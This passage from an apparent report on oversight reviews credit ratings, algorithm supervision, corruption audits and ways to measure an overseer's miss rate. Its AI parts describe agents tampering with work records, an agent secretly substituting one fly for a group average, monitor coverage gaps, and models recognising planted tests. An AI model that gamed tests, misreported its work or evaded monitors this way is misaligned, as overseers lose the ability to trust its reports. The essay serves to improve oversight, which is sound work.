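Many of these ratings were far too generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash of 2008, reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. A downgrade is not a default, and the rules were only one cause of the crisis. Requiring the same capital for every asset would also have given banks a reason to buy the riskiest ones, which pay the most. The case still strongly supports the net-harm argument, because the rules themselves allowed banks to take more risk when ratings were favourable.

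### People who are supposed to supervise machines

Governments often justify using a controversial algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that make or call for such promises. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an official approve each decision without much thought. Fourteen emphasised officials' freedom to overrule the algorithm, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

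Green then compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were right three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training helped only partly.

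According to Green, these oversight policies create a false sense of security that allows governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a defendant's computer-generated risk score when passing sentence, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and that its safety then depends on the judge's ability to spot its mistakes.

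The evidence that people are poor overseers is stronger than the evidence that oversight policies increase the use of algorithms. The Wisconsin court did make human discretion a condition of using the score, but Green doesn't estimate how many governments would have rejected an algorithm without the promise of oversight. There are also exceptions to the findings of poor oversight. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors, and people do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and to win public approval before using them.

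Oversight is harder still when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that users need to understand the agent, observe what it does, control what it may do and intervene in time. Companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and observation users need to know when to press it. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents, and anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

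Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could analyse the movement of fruit flies. One agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average the results across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reconstructed the agent's steps. The case shows that checking only the final answer can miss a serious mistake and that experts with enough time can find one, but it doesn't show how often either happens.

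An agent that rarely fails may be harder to oversee, because its users stop paying attention. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, adds that reviewers lose their skill once the AI does the work they used to practise. People may still be safer with such an agent. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 tasks and its user catches six, so four get through. A better agent makes one mistake in 100 tasks, but its complacent user catches only one mistake in five, so an average of 0.8 get through. The user is safer on each task despite being a worse overseer. But if she gives the agent ten times as many tasks, eight mistakes get through instead of four.

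Weak human oversight can also shift blame away from the people who chose the system. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they could not have prevented. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators. Green argues that the chief and the companies that supplied the technology deserved more of the blame, since the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

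### Imperfect audits that reduced corruption

Field experiments on corruption give the best evidence for the other side, because they measure what officials do when they expect a check. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project and read the findings aloud at an open village meeting. The other villages had the usual audit chance of about 4%.

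Olken measured corruption independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. On average, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in the villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in those expecting one. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, and one version of the analysis puts the reduction at only 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But according to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the reduction was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

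The auditors rarely found proof of theft. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural breaches, such as missing receipts, that could not support a prosecution. The audits reduced theft about as much where the auditors came only after the road was finished, which suggests that officials stole less because they expected a visit. Some may also have switched to favours the auditors did not look for. In the audited villages, relatives of the person running the project were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

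Brazil's federal government has audited towns' use of its money since 2003, choosing the towns by public lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend a week or two examining accounts and inspecting projects, then publish their findings. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared towns facing their first audit with towns the lottery had picked before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited towns, and an audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely.

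The effect of the whole programme could well be larger, because the comparison towns also knew that the lottery might pick them. Avis and colleagues found that an additional audit in a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media, where a mayor was likely to hear about it. Using a model, they attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences. The audits did not reduce mismanagement that fell short of corruption. They also describe a study from Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. Politicians there, unlike those in Brazil, could anticipate the audits.

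Neither study compared having audits to having no oversight at all, or tested whether audits made the public complacent. The auditors mostly published bad news, so people had few clean reports to rely on. But the studies show that a check can improve conduct even when it misses a lot, and anyone arguing that weak oversight does net harm has to account for that.

If the threat of inspection worked as well on boilers as it did on Indonesian roads, it would cut the number of dangerous plants from 100 to about 70. The weak inspector would find seven of those, leaving 63. If exposure then doubled, total harm would still be 26% higher than with no inspector. If exposure rose by only half, harm would be slightly lower. An inspector who misses nine problems in ten can therefore do some good, as long as plant operators fear inspection and the public doesn't trust it too much.

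### Which conditions decide?

Defenders of weak oversight also argue that people can improve a flawed body but not one that doesn't exist. In Gujarat, the researchers who reformed the audits could build on an existing legal duty to audit, a supply of auditors and a regulator that could punish polluters. Starting from nothing would have taken far longer.

However, a weak arrangement can take the place of a better one. Edelman asks whether Americans might have been better off if the Civil Rights Act had failed, since campaigners might have fought on for a stronger law. Dobbin takes this possibility seriously and cites the sociologist Anthony Chen, who thinks activists might have done better to wait for a bill that created an agency able to set standards for employers. Nobody can test this. The stronger law might never have come, and workers would have had less protection in the meantime. Still,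 if a weak law uses up the political will for a strong one, it may be wrong to compare the weak law only with having no law.

A flawed oversight body does not improve just because it survives. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, a later paper by Power, tries to explain why auditing keeps expanding despite wide criticism from academics and practitioners. Improvement requires somebody who measures how much the overseer misses and has the power to change how it works. It also takes time, and while a town can learn from a series of missing receipts, it may not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

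Whether weak oversight does net harm depends most on what a clean report allows people to do. Harm is most likely where the report gives permission or legal protection, as when a rating lets a bank hold more securities or a grievance procedure helps an employer defeat a lawsuit. The party being overseen then gains directly from a lenient overseer, and exposure to risk can rise even if nobody is fooled. Weak oversight is more likely to help where checks are hard to evade, bad findings have consequences and a good result brings no new privileges. The Indonesian and Brazilian audits came close to meeting these conditions.

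By this standard, METR's work at Anthropic carries less risk of net harm than the old ratings rules did, because METR's agreement gives the company no additional legal permissions. That would change if a legislature let AI companies use an evaluator's approval as a defence in court.

When people rely too much on a weak overseer, reducing that reliance may be better than abolishing the overseer. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, but it let the rating agencies keep rating bonds. The town council could similarly keep its inspector for her effect on the plants, and state on each of her letters that she misses nine out of ten problems.

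## How can one tell whether an overseer would notice a problem?

A council can state a boiler inspector's miss rate (the share of problems she fails to notice) on her letters only if somebody has measured it. The council can't work out the rate from her past letters, but it can test her on boilers with known faults, send a second inspector to check the same boilers, or hear from people who have seen the boilers themselves. Governments and fraud examiners have tried all three methods, sometimes with embarrassing results.

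### Planted faults

In a covert test, a tester plants problems and checks whether the overseer notices them. Because the tester knows what the overseer should find, the share of planted problems the overseer catches gives a direct estimate of its detection rate.

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had posed as passengers at US airports and tried to carry mock weapons and explosives past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. The screeners failed 67 of the 70 tests, according to ABC. In one test, a screener searched a tester by hand after he set off an alarm, but missed the fake bomb taped to his back. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that government officials confirmed the overall figure to CNN.

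Catching 3 of 70 is a detection rate of about 4%. Even allowing for chance, the true rate for such items was very probably below 12%. Passengers could not tell how low the rate was from seeing the scanners and the uniforms.

TSA's acting head lost his job over the disclosure. In September the inspector general, John Roth, finished another round of tests at eight airports and found "layers of security simply missing", as The Washington Times (2015) reported. He blamed technology, procedures and human error. Roth (2015) told Congress that the detailed results were justifiably secret, since they would help an attacker. But the secrecy also prevents travellers from using the results to judge how much to trust airport security.

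The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tests the guards at federal buildings in the same way. In GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), guards caught a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife in 14 of 27 tests. With so few tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The agency in charge of the guards ran nearly 500 tests of its own from 2020 to 2023, and guards missed the item in about half. With that many tests, the margin of error is only four or five percentage points either way.

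The problem persisted after it was measured. In 2010, GAO reported that some guards in the same force had missed items such as guns and knives in more than half of 53 earlier tests. The earlier and later tests differed, so they can't show whether the guards got better or worse, but 15 years later GAO was still recommending that the agency use its test results to improve the guards' performance.

A detection rate applies only to the kind of fault tested. When GAO tested veterans' medical centres, an investigator sat in a waiting room drinking from what looked like a bottle of alcohol. Government Executive (2026) reported that staff did not notice or respond in 25 of 26 tests. Investigators also got into offices, treatment rooms and other nonpublic areas at eight of 16 sites. These tests did not measure how well the guards would respond to a gun.

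### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an inspector catches all 60 faults that the council plants. She may have been lucky, so her miss rate for such faults could still be above zero. If her miss rate is m, her chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰. At a miss rate of 5% this chance is 4.6%, so the council can be about 95% confident that her miss rate is below 5%.

If an overseer catches every fault in n tests, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on her miss rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that she misses fewer than 1% of faults would therefore take about 300 tests without a miss. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which they aren't if the same fault is used sixty times, because those tests mostly show whether she can spot that one fault.

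Testers also have to plant faults wherever real ones might occur. Suppose a monitor covers 80% of an AI system's activity and catches 90% of the problems there. If problems are spread evenly, it catches 72% of them overall (0.8 × 0.9), but testers who plant faults only in the covered part will measure 90%. If half of the real problems occur in the fifth that the monitor doesn't cover, it catches only 45%, and even a monitor that caught everything in the covered part would catch only 50%. Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the filters were off, were this kind of gap in coverage.

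The difficulty of the planted faults matters as much as their location. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of obvious faults and 25% of subtle ones. If testers plant only obvious faults, it scores 95%, but if half of the real faults are subtle, it catches only 60% of them. Someone hiding a problem on purpose will choose a subtle one. Testers can easily make the mistake of planting only obvious faults because they tend to use problems people have already found, as the UK AI Security Institute did to check its cheating monitor.

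An overseer that fails an easy test has clearly done badly, but failing a very hard one may show little about its everyday work. According to Techdirt's *TSA*, the testers in the September 2015 airport tests had no special knowledge or training, so the screeners could not blame their poor results on unusually skilled opponents.

### Sending a second inspector

A second inspection measures how an overseer handles real problems rather than invented ones. The back-checks in Gujarat worked this way. The longest American record of such inspections comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

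A hospital must meet federal safety conditions to receive Medicare payments. About four in five hospitals show that they do by passing a private accreditor's inspection, typically for a fee. For decades, CMS had state inspectors re-inspect a sample of these hospitals within 60 days, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS suspended the repeat inspections in March 2020, so its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) contains the last results. The table shows those for fiscal year 2019. The last column is calculated from the others.

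| Type of facility | Inspected again | State found a serious problem | Accreditor had missed one | Official "disparity rate" | Share of problem facilities where the accreditor missed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

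The official rate divides the misses by all the facilities that the state inspected, including those where it found nothing serious. Accreditors missed a serious problem at seven out of eight problem facilities among both hospitals and home health agencies, but the rate makes them appear to do about five times better with home health agencies because those had fewer serious problems to miss. The regulation that defines the rate includes an example with the same flaw, which CustomsMobile reproduces. The accreditor in the example catches the problems at only 22 of 60 facilities, but its disparity rate is 19%.

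The last column is also imperfect. A facility counts as missed if the accreditor overlooked even one serious problem, so the figures may understate the share of individual problems that accreditors found. State inspectors can also be wrong, and a hospital can change in 60 days. But timing alone could explain the results only if most of those 42 hospitals had developed a serious new problem within 60 days of passing.

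CMS has now given up this measurement. Under a rule it published in June 2026, which takes effect in June 2027, government observers will watch accreditors as they work. The observers will calculate the share of Medicare's conditions that the accreditor should have examined but did not. In a pilot at 11 hospitals, that share averaged 10%.

The old 42% and the 10% measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence of a great improvement. An accreditor can examine every condition on the list and still miss what is wrong, as the boiler inspector did when she read every line of a misleading log. PCAOB inspections have a similar limit because they mainly check the auditor's evidence, not the company's accounts.

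Hospitals had good reasons to want the change. The AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, supported it because repeat inspections burdened hospitals and disrupted patient care. Others told CMS that it was unfair to judge an accreditor by the state of a hospital weeks after its inspection. Observers can also learn why accreditors miss things. In the pilot, they found that some accreditors kept to a strict timetable whatever they came across, and that some may have accepted a hospital's word as proof that it complied.

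However, people work differently when watched, and CMS told the accreditors in the pilot which visits it would observe. It saw no sign that they sent their best teams. CMS wants future visits to surprise the accreditors, but may not always enforce this because scheduling is difficult. CMS (2026) also reports that some accreditors had warned facilities of inspections or let them pick periods without any.

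In 2019 the repeat inspections covered 3% of accredited hospitals. If CMS had kept even that small sample, it could have checked whether accreditors who score well when observed also miss fewer problems.

### People who can go round the watched party

Some evidence reaches overseers without passing through the managers they are checking. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members how the frauds they investigated were discovered. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, in 143 countries and territories.

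| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Review by management | 13% |
| By accident | 4% |
| External audit | 2% |

Outside auditors examined the accounts of 83% of the organisations, but twice as many frauds came to light by accident as through those audits. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

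The survey leaves out every fraud that nobody discovered, so these figures are not detection rates. A tip may also have exposed a fraud that an auditor might have found later. Auditors look mainly for errors large enough to mislead a reader of the accounts, and half of these frauds cost $104,000 or less, which a big company's auditor might reasonably overlook. The survey is still a strong reason not to treat a clean audit as evidence that nobody is stealing.

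ACFE found that organisations with a formal way to report suspicions, such as a hotline, lost a median of $100,000 per fraud, compared with $150,000 at those without one, and discovered the fraud about six months sooner. Hotlines may not explain the whole difference, because better-run organisations may be more likely to have them. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, which helps little if the supervisor is involved or if the report goes no further, as happened to the warnings of the FAA's representatives at Boeing.

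An overseer can test its own complaint channel by sending a false tip through it, as New York's Comptroller did by calling the city's helpline. It should do this before treating a lack of complaints as good news.

Tips can also help estimate how often an overseer notices problems. Suppose workers report ten real faults at plants the inspector recently visited, and she had already recorded three of them. Her detection rate for faults of that sort is then roughly 30%. This estimate may be too low, because workers have less reason to report a fault she is already dealing with. It could also be too high, since she and the workers may miss the same hidden corrosion.

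### An invented evaluator

One can combine these methods to judge a single overseer. Imagine that an evaluator, Larch, reviews an AI developer, Corvid, every three months. Its latest report found no sign that Corvid's AI agents had tampered with the records of their own work. Larch mentions that it caught all 60 tampered records planted by its own staff, so a trusting reader might assume that it detects at least 95% of tampered records.

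Larch's staff had copied those 60 problems from incidents they already knew about. When another team planted 40 subtler ones, Larch found 24. A careful reader therefore starts with a 60% detection rate and asks questions about it.

*Where does the evidence come from?* Larch reads logs that Corvid exports from its own computers. The logs cover 80% of what the agents do, which lowers the rate to 48%.

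Corvid may withhold commercially sensitive records, and nobody outside Corvid knows how many would have revealed tampering. If we assume a quarter, the rate falls to 36%.

*Has Larch ever reported against Corvid?* It has done so twice in eight reviews, over Corvid's objections. That is a good sign, so the reader assumes Larch would report nine out of ten of the problems it found, which gives about 32%. If Larch had never criticised Corvid, that would be weaker evidence of timidity than it seems, because if one review in ten had a real problem, even a perfect evaluator would have a 43% chance of finding nothing in eight reviews.

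Corvid fixed the first problem within weeks but argued about the second for five months. Its response affects control, though not the detection rate. If Corvid acts promptly on half of what Larch reports, only about 16% of problems are noticed and fixed in time.

*Can Larch publish its findings, and can Corvid dismiss it?* Corvid can delete passages without showing that anything was removed, and can end the contract with a month's notice. Suppose one serious finding in four disappears from the public version, either because Corvid deletes it or because Larch softens it to keep the contract. The public's detection rate is then about 24%.

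Suppose the chance of tampering was 10% before the report, and that Larch never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the clean report would lower that chance to about 0.6% if Larch's detection rate were 95%, but at 24% it lowers the chance only to about 7.8%.

Several of these numbers are guesses, so it helps to try others. If Corvid's deletions hide only one revealing record in 20, and Larch loses only one finding in 20 at each of the last two steps, reporting and publication, the detection rate is 41% and the chance of tampering is about 6%. The guesses have a limited effect because the two measured weaknesses, subtle faults and incomplete logs, already keep the detection rate below 50%.

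Giving Larch direct access to all of Corvid's logs, a fixed term and the right to publish would help most. The rate would rise from 24% to 54% without Larch becoming more skilled. Even requiring Corvid to mark its deletions would help, because readers could see that the report might not be clean.

### Disasters without a track record, and tests that leak

None of these methods can directly measure how an overseer would handle a disaster that has never happened. By the logic of the rule of three, 20 years without an accident at a plant rule out only annual risks above about 14%. A company that has run powerful AI agents for three years without a catastrophe can't rule out an annual risk of 60% from that record alone. Few people would think the risk is that high, but their reasons have to come from something other than that record.

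Testers use stand-ins, such as near misses, simulations and harmless versions of the dangerous act. They have to judge how well these predict an overseer's performance in a real catastrophe. An AI monitor that catches today's models tampering with a log may miss a more capable model doing it in a way the testers didn't think of.

Overseers can also game tests of their own work. A guard who hears that testers are in the building will search bags more carefully that day. A monitoring team that knows which faults the testers planted can tune its software to find them, which raises its score without improving its detection of other faults. An AI monitor might recognise a planted fault as artificial, much as models recognise safety tests.

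Testers can make their tests harder to game by mixing planted faults with real work, changing the faults often and keeping the timing secret. It also helps if the tester doesn't answer to the overseer. TSA's screeners, for example, had no say over the inspector general's tests, whereas Larch wrote its own 60 tests and got a perfect score.
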